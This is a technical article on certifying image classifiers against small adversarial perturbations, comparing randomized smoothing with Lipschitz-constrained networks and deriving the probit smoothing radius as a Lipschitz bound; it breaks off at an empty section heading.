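# Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz certification: shared theory and hybrid methods

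## Two ways to certify a classifier against small input changes

Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz certification are two methods for proving that a classifier's prediction stays the same when its input changes slightly. Both come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network answer wrongly. Biggio, Szegedy and their colleagues described the problem in 2013 and 2014. The best-known defence, adversarial training, adds attacked images to the training set, but researchers can measure its success only against the attacks they try. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) lists several such empirical defences that stronger attacks later broke. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated size.

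The usual measure of a perturbation's size is the L2 norm. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the pixels, its L2 norm $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Cohen and colleagues point out that when pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of norm 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 steps of an ordinary image file, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

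Every input lies at some distance from the nearest point where the classifier's prediction changes. Computing this distance exactly is infeasible for large networks, so certification methods instead compute a certified radius, within which the prediction provably cannot change. This radius is a lower bound on the true distance, so a small one may mean that the classifier is fragile at that input or that the bound is loose.

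Robustness and certifiability are separate properties. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A network trained on heavily distorted images may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. A certificate also does not show that a prediction is correct, since a classifier can misclassify an image and provably give the same wrong answer throughout a large ball around it. For this reason, the standard metric is certified accuracy at radius $r$, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least $r$. At $r = 0$ this is ordinary accuracy. The area under the curve of certified accuracy against $r$ is the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the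 test set with misclassified inputs counted as zero.

### A margin divided by a Lipschitz constant

The older idea is to bound how fast the scores can change. Let $F$ be the function that maps an input to its vector of class scores. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of $F$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change, so that

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs. A score vector that moves slowly needs a long way to change its winner, and the distance depends on the head start, which is the margin: the highest score minus the second highest.

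Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turned this into a certificate in a few lines. Suppose class A wins at $x$ and B is any other class. A perturbation $\delta$ changes A's score by some amount $a$ and B's by some amount $b$. Both are coordinates of the same vector, so $a^2 + b^2 \le L^2\|\delta\|_2^2$. The gap between A and B shrinks by at most $|a| + |b|$, and for a fixed sum of squares that total is largest when the two are equal, which makes it $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. A stays ahead of B as long as this is less than the gap at the start. Since no rival is closer than the runner-up, the certified radius is

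$$R = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

This is a linear radius: double the margin and the radius doubles.

If a network with $L = 2$ scores an image 2.4 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog", with every other class lower, the margin is 1.4 and the certified radius is $1.4/(2\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.495. An input change of that size can move the score vector by at most 0.99. In the worst case, "cat" falls by 0.7 and "dog" rises by 0.7, so they tie at 1.7.

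A large margin alone doesn't show that a classifier is robust. Multiplying the last layer by ten makes every margin ten times larger, but it does the same to $L$, so the certified radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues plot an example for one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. An ordinary residual network has a margin of 10.2 at that image, but the margin can fall to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which requires a margin of only about 0.34 under the formula.

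All of this requires the value of $L$, or at least an upper bound on it. Computing the exact constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so practitioners bound it layer by layer. A fully connected or convolutional layer is a linear map plus a bias. The bias does not affect the layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the spectral norm of the linear map, the largest factor by which the map stretches any vector. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. If one layer stretches distances by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, the two together stretch them by at most $L_1 L_2$, so the product of the constants of all the layers is an upper bound on $L$.

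The product is a valid bound but often a very loose one. It is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound above a million. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, computed a product of $2.34 \times 10^{10}$ for a 110-layer residual network, while a search for steep directions near the test inputs found a constant of about 235. With the product as the bound, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of $3 \times 10^{-10}$, which is too small to be useful.

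The figure of 235 estimates a local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio over pairs of inputs inside a stated ball around $x$. A local constant never exceeds the global one, and it is enough to certify perturbations that stay inside the ball. But the certificate needs a proven upper bound on the constant, and a search gives only a lower bound. Values found by search therefore explain why networks are more robust than their product bounds suggest, but they cannot certify that robustness.

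Training can close much of this gap. Tsuzuku and colleagues added $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to the score of every wrong class during training, where $c$ is the desired certified radius, so that the loss becomes small only when the correct class leads by more than the certificate requires. They then estimated how loose each step of the certificate was. In a small network trained without this term, their upper bound on $L$ was about 40 times their estimate of the global constant, which was 1.13 times the local one. The perturbations found by an actual attack were 1.82 times as large as the radius computed from the local constant. With the added term, the three factors were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. Most of the looseness therefore came from the layer-by-layer bound, and the training removed it.

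Later work mostly builds networks from layers that each have a constant of at most 1, which bounds the product by 1. Brau and colleagues sort these constructions by where they impose the constraint. One option is to add a penalty to the loss that pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves lengths, but the resulting matrices are only approximately orthogonal. A second option is to leave the trainable parameters free and compute the weights from them with a formula whose output always satisfies the constraint. For instance, the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$ is orthogonal for every square matrix $\theta$. A third is to restrict the optimizer to steps that stay on the set of orthogonal matrices. The designer still has to train for large margins, since a network with $L = 1$ and tiny margins gives correct certificates that are close to zero.

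The product bound becomes much tighter, though how tight depends on the network. For LiResNet, one of these Lipschitz-controlled architectures, Delattre and colleagues report a product bound of 37, compared with a local estimate of 22.

### Averaging over Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing puts no condition on the network at all. It starts from a base classifier $f$, which may be any function from inputs to classes, and builds a second one, the smoothed classifier $g$. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of $x$ independently, note the class that $f$ returns, and repeat without end; $g(x)$ is the class that turns up most often:

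$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Some variants average soft scores, such as softmax outputs, and pick the class with the highest average. The vote is the special case in which the predicted class for each noisy input scores 1 and every other class scores 0.

Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method as a certified defence, and Li and colleagues improved their guarantee, but both radii were smaller than they needed to be. Cohen and colleagues found the best possible one. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most frequent class under noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the probit, the inverse of the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. Then $g$ keeps its prediction within

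$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

This probit radius follows from a Lipschitz property of Gaussian averages, which is that the probit of each class probability changes at a rate of at most $1/\sigma$. The radius is tight because, for any perturbation longer than $R$, some base classifier with the same two probabilities changes its smoothed prediction. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about $f$.

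The rival classes together have probability $1 - p_A$, so $p_B$ cannot exceed that. Putting $1 - p_A$ in its place gives the one-class form

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

which needs a single probability. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.90$ and $p_B = 0.06$, the two-class form gives 0.71 and the one-class form 0.64. The loss is modest here because one rival holds most of the remaining probability, which Cohen and colleagues observed to be typical. It is total when the winner has less than half. At $p_A = 0.45$ and $p_B = 0.20$ the two-class radius is 0.18 and the one-class form certifies nothing.

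Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly when $f$ is a neural network. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimate it by sampling, in a procedure that most later work takes as its starting point:

1. Run the base classifier on $n_0 = 100$ noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as a guess at the winner.
2. Run it on $n = 100{,}000$ fresh noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
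3. From the count, compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on $p_A$. This is the standard exact confidence bound for a proportion, and it lies above the true value with probability at most $\alpha$, the failure probability, here 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class together with $\sigma$ times the probit of the bound. Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses a fresh sample because a class can win the first step partly by chance, so reusing the same draws would tend to overestimate its probability. A wrong guess in the first step does little harm, because the lower bound for a class that is not the true winner will rarely exceed one half, and the procedure abstains when it doesn't. The one-class form also keeps the statistics simple. The two-class form needs bounds that hold for several classes at once, and the simplest way to get them is to divide $\alpha$ by the number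 of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet.

How much does the sampling cost in radius? If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.989, and the certificate is $2.29\sigma$ where the observed share of 0.99 would have given $2.33\sigma$. That is a small loss. The trouble comes at the top end, where the probit climbs steeply and small differences in $p_A$ translate into large differences in radius. Suppose all 100,000 copies agree. A class with true probability $p$ produces such a run with probability $p^n$, so the lower bound is the value at which $p^n = \alpha$, namely

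$$\alpha^{1/n} = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.999931,$$

whose probit is 3.81. No input can receive a certified radius above about $3.8\sigma$, even if $f$ returns the same class everywhere and the true radius is infinite. More samples hardly help. A million of them raise the cap to about $4.35\sigma$.

The certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 show the cap. The second column of this table gives the cap, $3.81\sigma$, and the accuracy in each row falls to zero once the radius exceeds it.

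| Noise level σ | Largest possible radius | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

Raising $\sigma$ lifts the cap, but more noise also hides more of the image, so accuracy in the $r = 0$ column falls from 83% to 47%. The base classifier must also be able to classify noisy images, which an ordinary network cannot do, so Cohen and colleagues added noise of the same level to the training data.

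### What each certificate costs, and what it guarantees

A Lipschitz certificate takes almost no extra computation at test time. The bound on $L$ needs computing only once, after training, and the single forward pass that gives each prediction also gives its margin. However, the model must come from a restricted family whose scores cannot change quickly with the input, even where that would help accuracy. This excludes some popular designs, such as the standard attention layer at the core of the transformer architecture, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

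Smoothing works with any architecture but requires a lot of computation. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Prediction without a radius is much faster. On ImageNet, it took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, although the procedure then abstained on 12% of the images. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) note in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* that the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many.

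The guarantees also differ in that the Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and the smoothing certificate is probabilistic. A Lipschitz radius is valid whenever the bound on $L$ is correct. The ideal smoothed classifier $g$ is also deterministic. Its prediction at $x$ and the value of $p_A$ are fixed, and the probit radius computed from $p_A$ holds with certainty. The smoothing certificate is probabilistic only because the procedure uses a finite sample. The parameter $\alpha$ bounds the probability that this sample produces a radius that is too large, not the probability that an attack inside a valid radius succeeds, which is zero.

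With $\alpha = 0.001$, the expected number of false certificates on a test set is at most one per thousand inputs. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy and give a formula that converts them into a lower bound on the true value. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the formula converts a reported 61% into a lower bound of 60.8% at 99.9% confidence. Ignoring the difference has little effect on comparisons with deterministic methods, at least at this $\alpha$.

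The certificate applies to $g$, but the program that someone runs returns a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input. Near the edge of the certified ball, the class that $g$ returns may have only slightly more than half the votes, so an attacker who cannot change $g$'s answer can still make the program abstain much of the time.

Deterministic certificates can also fail, because their guarantees assume exact real arithmetic and correct bounds. The usual algorithm for spectral norms approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an $L$ that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors in a published Lipschitz certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of a handwritten-digit test set at radius 1.58 even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

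For a two-class linear classifier, which predicts by the sign of $w^\top x + b$, the two methods certify the same radius. The score $w^\top x + b$ has Lipschitz constant $\|w\|_2$, and dividing its absolute value by this constant gives $|w^\top x + b|/\|w\|_2$, the exact distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged at any noise level, and that the probit radius equals this distance when computed from the exact probability.

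## Why averaging over Gaussian noise makes a classifier Lipschitz

The Lipschitz radius and the smoothing radius coincide for linear classifiers, and the connection extends to any base classifier. Averaging a classifier's scores over Gaussian noise limits how fast they can change. The probit radius is then a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, where the margin is measured between probits instead of probabilities. The proof needs some calculus and one rearrangement argument.

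Fix a class and let $h(x)$ be the base classifier's score for it, a number between 0 and 1. For a base classifier that votes, $h$ takes only the values 0 and 1. The smoothed score is

$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x+\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Analysts call $\bar h$ the Weierstrass transform of $h$. Besides the restriction on its range, $h$ only has to be measurable. Measurability makes the average well defined, and every classifier used in practice is measurable.

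### The slope of a smoothed score

The base score may jump from 0 to 1 at a decision boundary, so it need not have a gradient there. The smoothed score has one everywhere. To see this, write $t = x + \varepsilon$ for the noisy copy and express the average as an integral over $t$:

$$\bar h(x) = \frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}} \int h(t)\, \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|t-x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\, dt,$$

where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. The input $x$ now appears only in the exponential, which is smooth. Differentiating the exponential with respect to $x$ multiplies it by $(t-x)/\sigma^2$, and $t-x$ is just the noise $\varepsilon$. Therefore

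$$\nabla \bar h(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, h(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The gradient is the average of the noise vectors, each weighted by the score at the corresponding noisy input, and it contains no derivative of $h$. Statisticians call this formula Stein's lemma.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) also tried the formula as an attack in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. To lower a class's smoothed score, an attacker could draw noise, multiply each draw by the score it produces, average the results, and step in the opposite direction. This gradient estimate is correct on average, even when the base classifier returns only a class and its own gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. The attack was weak, probably because the estimate varies too much. A rough calculation supports this. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates.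 With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a score near 1, a single draw gives a vector of length about 111, and the average of 128 draws still has a random error of length about 10. The true gradient has length at most 0.8, as the next step shows.

### The steepest base is a half-space

Choose a unit vector $u$ as the direction in which to move the input. The slope of $\bar h$ in that direction is $u \cdot \nabla \bar h(x)$. The component of the noise along $u$, divided by $\sigma$, is a standard Gaussian number; call it $Z$. The gradient formula becomes

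$$u \cdot \nabla \bar h(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[Z\, h(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

To find the largest possible slope, imagine designing $h$ freely, with any score between 0 and 1 for each noisy copy. Copies with positive $Z$ add to the expectation, so they should score 1. Copies with negative $Z$ subtract from it, so they should score 0. The steepest base score is therefore the indicator of a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. Here the boundary passes through $x$ and is perpendicular to $u$. With $\varphi$ for the standard Gaussian density, the expectation is

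$$\int_0^\infty z\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \varphi(0) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\nabla \bar h(x)\|_2 \le \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx \frac{0.40}{\sigma}.$$

At $\sigma = 0.5$, a smoothed score can change by at most 0.80 per unit of L2 distance. This bound is the same for a CIFAR-10 image and an ImageNet image with 150,528 coordinates, because it depends only on the noise along one direction.

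The first lemma in the appendix of Salman and colleagues has a constant twice as large, $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$. Their proof uses only $|h| \le 1$, which would also allow a score of $-1$ for every copy with negative $Z$. In 2023, Delattre and colleagues removed the factor of 2 and credited the improvement to an added assumption that the base classifier is Lipschitz, with an arbitrarily large constant. The half-space argument shows that the smaller constant holds without that assumption. It also follows from the second, more important lemma of Salman and colleagues.

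### The same question with the average held fixed

The half-space through $x$ has an average score of exactly one half at $x$. A class that wins 99% of the noisy copies has an average score of 0.99 there, so the bound $0.40/\sigma$ is too pessimistic for it. A tighter bound is the largest slope at $x$ among base scores whose average at $x$ equals a given $p$.

The answer is again a half-space, now shifted so that it has the right probability. Let $c = -\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so that $Z$ exceeds $c$ with probability $p$, and let $k$ be the score that is 1 where $Z \ge c$ and 0 elsewhere. Take any other score $h$ with the same average. Since $k - h$ has expectation zero, subtracting the constant $c$ from $Z$ changes nothing:

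$$\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,(k-h)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Z-c)(k-h)\big] \ge 0.$$

The inequality holds because the product is never negative. Where $Z > c$, the score $k$ is 1 and $h$ cannot exceed it, so both factors are non-negative. Where $Z < c$, the score $k$ is 0 and $h$ cannot be lower, so neither factor is positive. No score with average $p$ therefore has a steeper slope than $k$. Salman and colleagues reach the same conclusion with an exchange argument. If $h$ differs from $k$, moving some of its weight from points with low $Z$ to points with high $Z$ keeps the average the same and raises the slope.

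For the half-space the expectation of $Zk$ is $\int_c^\infty z\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \varphi(c)$, and $\varphi$ is symmetric, so

$$\|\nabla \bar h(x)\|_2 \le \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)\big)}{\sigma}, \qquad p = \bar h(x).$$

At $\sigma = 0.5$, the bound on the slope is 0.80 when $p = 0.5$, 0.35 when $p = 0.9$ and 0.053 when $p = 0.99$. A smoothed score close to 0 or 1 must change slowly. The bound is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, the constant from the previous step.

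The probit now removes the dependence on $p$. The derivative of $\Phi^{-1}$ at $p$ is $1/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, exactly the reciprocal of the factor in the bound. By the chain rule,

$$\big\|\nabla\, \Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h(x)\big)\big\|_2 = \frac{\|\nabla \bar h(x)\|_2}{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)\big)} \le \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

Integrating this slope along the line segment between two inputs shows that the probit of the smoothed score is Lipschitz with constant $1/\sigma$. The probit is infinite at 0 and 1, but a smoothed score reaches those values only if the base score is 0 almost everywhere or 1 almost everywhere. In that case the smoothed score is constant, so no certificate is needed.

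The probit is the right scale because it converts a probability into a distance from a flat boundary, in units of the noise level. Suppose the class occupies a half-space and $x$ lies inside it at distance $s$ from the boundary. A noisy copy of $x$ stays inside with probability $\Phi(s/\sigma)$, whose probit is $s/\sigma$. For a class region of any other shape, the probit gives the distance at which a flat boundary would produce the same probability. By the lemma, moving the input by some distance can reduce this equivalent distance by at most the same amount.

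### Recovering the smoothing radius

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the smoothed scores of the top two classes at $x$. A perturbation $\delta$ lowers the probit of A by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ and raises the probit of B by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$. The gap between them shrinks by at most $2\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$, so A stays ahead of B as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

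The right-hand side is the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved for votes. The remaining classes start below the runner-up, so they cannot score higher than A within this radius either. The Lipschitz argument also applies to averages of soft scores, because it only requires values between 0 and 1.

Brau and colleagues use this derivation in their October 2026 tutorial, in a section entitled "Randomized Smoothing is Lipschitz". They present smoothing as a Lipschitz constraint in the probit coordinate, which the averaging imposes for any network architecture. As with Lipschitz networks, the constraint applies to the scores that determine the prediction. The predicted class cannot be a Lipschitz function of the input because it jumps at the decision boundary.

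The certificate here divides by $2/\sigma$, while the certificate for Lipschitz networks divides by $\sqrt{2}\,L$. With two classes, these divisors are equal. The two probabilities sum to 1, so their probits are equal and opposite, and both can change at the full rate $1/\sigma$. The vector of both probits therefore has Lipschitz constant $L = \sqrt{2}/\sigma$, which gives $\sqrt{2}\,L = 2/\sigma$.

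The same half-space that maximizes the slope shows why we cannot certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. Cohen and colleagues found that the worst base classifier for a given perturbation $\delta$ is linear, with boundaries perpendicular to $\delta$. Class A fills a half-space behind $x$, class B fills one ahead of it in the direction of $\delta$, and other classes fill any strip between them. As the input moves along $\delta$, A's probit falls and B's probit rises, each at a rate of $1/\sigma$, and the two classes tie at distance $R$. Since this construction works in every direction, the perturbations we can certify from the two probabilities form exactly a ball of radius $R$.

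Fixing $\sigma$ also fixes the Lipschitz constant, so this certificate can then grow only if the margin between the probits grows. Salman and colleagues increased the margin by adversarially training the smoothed classifier. They searched for a perturbed image that lowered the correct class's average score over several noisy copies, then trained the base classifier on noisy copies of that image. They left the certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues unchanged. With the best model chosen at each radius, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier directly, produced noticeably lower certified accuracy, even when they added noise to the attacked images.

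### How much the probit gains over a linear radius

The constant $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ for the probabilities themselves already gives a valid certificate. With two classes, the scores are $p$ and $1-p$, and the margin is $2p-1$. Each score changes at a rate of at most $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the gap closes at no more than twice that rate, and the linear radius is

$$R_{\text{linear}} = \sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\,\Big(p - \frac{1}{2}\Big), \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad R_{\text{probit}} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

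The table shows both at $\sigma = 0.5$, with exact probabilities. The second column uses the larger constant from the first lemma in Salman et al.

| Probability of the top class | Linear radius, constant from the first lemma | Linear radius, halved constant | Probit radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
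| 0.999 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.55 |

Near one half, the last two columns agree because the smoothed score can be as steep there as the linear bound assumes. Salman and colleagues say that their two lemmas give the same guarantee when the gap between the classes is small. This is true with the halved constant, but with the constant they printed, the linear radius is only half the probit radius even for small gaps.

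The linear radius is at most $\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about $1.25\sigma$, because it equals the margin divided by a fixed constant and the margin cannot exceed 1. The probit radius grows without bound as $p$ approaches 1, and at $p = 0.99$ it is nearly twice the linear radius.

Following the score outward from $x$ shows where the difference comes from. Start at $p = 0.99$ with $\sigma = 0.5$. The linear certificate assumes that the score falls at 0.80 per unit of distance from the beginning, so it allows for a score of 0.59 at distance 0.5 and a tie at 0.61. But a smoothed score of 0.99 can fall at a rate of only 0.053, about a fifteenth of that. The rate rises as the score drops, and it reaches 0.80 only when the score reaches one half. Following the steepest permitted descent gives

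$$p(r) = \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(0.99) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which is still 0.91 at distance 0.5 and 0.63 at distance 1.0. The tie comes at 1.16. The linear certificate is too small because it applies the steepest slope, which occurs only at the decision boundary, to the whole path.

The loss matters in practice. At $\sigma = 0.25$ a linear radius cannot exceed 0.31, but Cohen and colleagues certified 42% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.5 with that noise level. The probit radius has a limit too, because of sampling error, but with 100,000 samples that limit is about $3.8\sigma$, three times the limit of the linear radius with exact probabilities.

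### Another proof, and an older inequality

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives a second proof of the probit lemma, from the same year. The proof avoids derivatives by comparing the noise around $x$ with the noise around $x + \delta$, which are two Gaussians that differ only in their centres. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, the set that best separates two distributions consists of the points where the ratio of their densities is highest. For two shifted Gaussians this ratio depends only on the position along $\delta$, so the best set is a half-space perpendicular to $\delta$. A score with average $p$ at $x$ therefore has an average of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$ at $x + \delta$. Taking the probit of both sides gives the Lipschitz bound.

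The comparison that Levine and colleagues borrowed from Cohen and colleagues covers only functions whose outputs are 0 or 1, but those outputs can be random. Levine and colleagues therefore replaced a score of, for example, 0.7 with a random output that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. This leaves the averages unchanged, so the result also holds for functions with any scores between 0 and 1.

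They needed this generality because they were certifying saliency maps, which assign each pixel of an image a number for its influence on the prediction. An attacker can distort such a map without changing the predicted class. Levine and colleagues averaged the map, with its values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, over Gaussian noise and used the probit bound to certify how many of the $K$ highest-ranked pixels must remain among the top $K$. Unlike class probabilities, these averages do not sum to 1 and may rise and fall together, but the bound still holds because the argument treats each average separately.

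The application also shows that a Lipschitz constant guarantees little without a margin. With 50 noisy copies, the number suggested by earlier work on averaged saliency maps, the sampling error alone required a gap of at least 0.79 between two pixels' averages before the method could certify their order. Levine and colleagues raised the number of copies to 8,192, which cut the sampling error from 0.395 to 0.031, but the certificates still guaranteed almost nothing. Useful certificates appeared only after they set the largest values in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging, although the constant $1/\sigma$ was the same in every case.

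The factor $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, which probabilists call the Gaussian isoperimetric profile, is decades older than randomized smoothing. An isoperimetric inequality shows which shape of a given size has the smallest boundary. In ordinary space, with size measured by volume, that shape is a ball. In the mid-1970s Christer Borell, and independently Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson, proved that it is a half-space when size is measured by Gaussian probability. The boundary of a half-space with probability $p$ has measure $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$. Equivalently, if a set has probability $p$ under standard Gaussian noise, the set of all points within distance $r$ of it has probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r)$.

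Smoothing involves shifting the set rather than enlarging it, which reverses the inequality. Shifting a set of probability $p$ by distance $r$ gives a probability of at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r)$. For a half-space, moving the boundary outward by $r$ is both a shift and an enlargement, so both inequalities become equalities. For other shapes, both inequalities are strict. For example, the interval from $-1$ to 1 has probability 0.683. Shifting it by 0.5 gives 0.625, and enlarging it by 0.5 at each end gives 0.866. A half-space that also starts at 0.683 reaches 0.835 when its boundary moves outward by 0.5.

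In 1996, Dominique Bakry and Michel Ledoux extended the isoperimetric inequality from sets to functions for a wide class of random diffusions, of which Gaussian noise is the basic case. One of their inequalities bounds the gradient of an averaged function by this same profile, which is the key step behind the probit lemma. Neither of the two 2019 papers cites this literature. Their contribution was to use the bound to certify neural networks and to give short proofs for the Gaussian case.

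### How far the identity goes

The proof does not assume that the base score is continuous. For example, a one-dimensional score that is 1 for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise has an infinite Lipschitz constant because it jumps at 0. Its smoothed version is $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, whose probit is $x/\sigma$. This probit has slope $1/\sigma$ everywhere, which equals the bound, so no smaller constant holds for all base classifiers. Linear classifiers in any dimension also attain the bound at every point.

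Smoothing a more erratic base classifier gives the same Lipschitz constant but a smaller margin. Suppose the base score alternates between 0 and 1 in equal stripes, and each pair of stripes has total width $\sigma$. About half the noisy copies of any input then score 1. Expanding the stripes as a sum of sine waves shows that the smoothed score stays within $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$ of one half. The smoothed score still crosses one half at regular intervals, so the smoothed classifier makes definite predictions, but no certified radius exceeds about $4 \times 10^{-9}\sigma$. Useful certificates therefore need a base classifier that answers consistently on noisy inputs, even though the theorem holds without this.

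The Lipschitz bound requires the score to have a bounded range. A linear score $w^\top x$ is unbounded, and smoothing leaves it unchanged because the noise averages out. Its Lipschitz constant is still $\|w\|_2$, which can be arbitrarily large. Averaging a network's raw outputs over noise therefore doesn't give a constant that depends on $\sigma$ alone. The outputs must first be bounded, for example by a vote or a softmax.

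For a base classifier whose boundary is curved or has several parts, the true radius is usually larger than the certificate. Let class A occupy the interval from $-1$ to 1, let class B occupy everything else, and set $\sigma = 1$. At the centre A has probability 0.683, so the probit radius is 0.48. Under the actual smoothed score, B takes over only at a distance of about 0.93, nearly twice as far. The certificate is smaller because it uses only the probability 0.683, which is also consistent with a base classifier whose whole boundary lies on one side of the centre. Knowing that the gradient of the smoothed score at the centre is zero, by symmetry, would exclude that case.

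Every smoothed score has a $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz probit, but many functions with such a probit are not Gaussian averages. A Gaussian average has derivatives of every order, because each derivative can act on the exponential instead of on $h$. The function $\Phi(|x|/\sigma)$ has the $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz probit $|x|/\sigma$, but it has a kink at zero, so no base score averages to it.

Some smooth functions also satisfy the probit condition but cannot be produced by Gaussian averaging. The condition allows a score to oscillate around one half with period $\sigma$ and amplitude about 0.06. Among base scores with that period, the stripes produce the largest wave of that period after averaging, and its amplitude is only $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$. Averaging therefore removes far more fine detail than the certificate requires. A Lipschitz network can retain some of that detail. If its score $s$ for a two-class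 problem has Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$, then $\Phi(s)$ satisfies the same probit condition as a smoothed score, and the certified radius is $\sigma|s|$, which takes one forward pass to compute.

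## What a Lipschitz base classifier adds to the smoothing certificate

The probit radius is tight only because the base classifier may be any measurable function. The worst case is a half-space classifier, whose score jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary. A finite Lipschitz constant rules out such a jump. For example, if each of a network's scores has constant 2, a score needs a distance of at least 0.5 to rise from 0 to 1. A larger radius is therefore possible for such a network, because the worst case assumed by the standard certificate cannot occur.

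A Lipschitz base classifier helps only if the smoothed classifier averages soft scores, such as softmax outputs. A hard vote switches abruptly from one class to another at the decision boundary, however smooth the network is, so the votes being averaged have no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Extra information from the noisy copies

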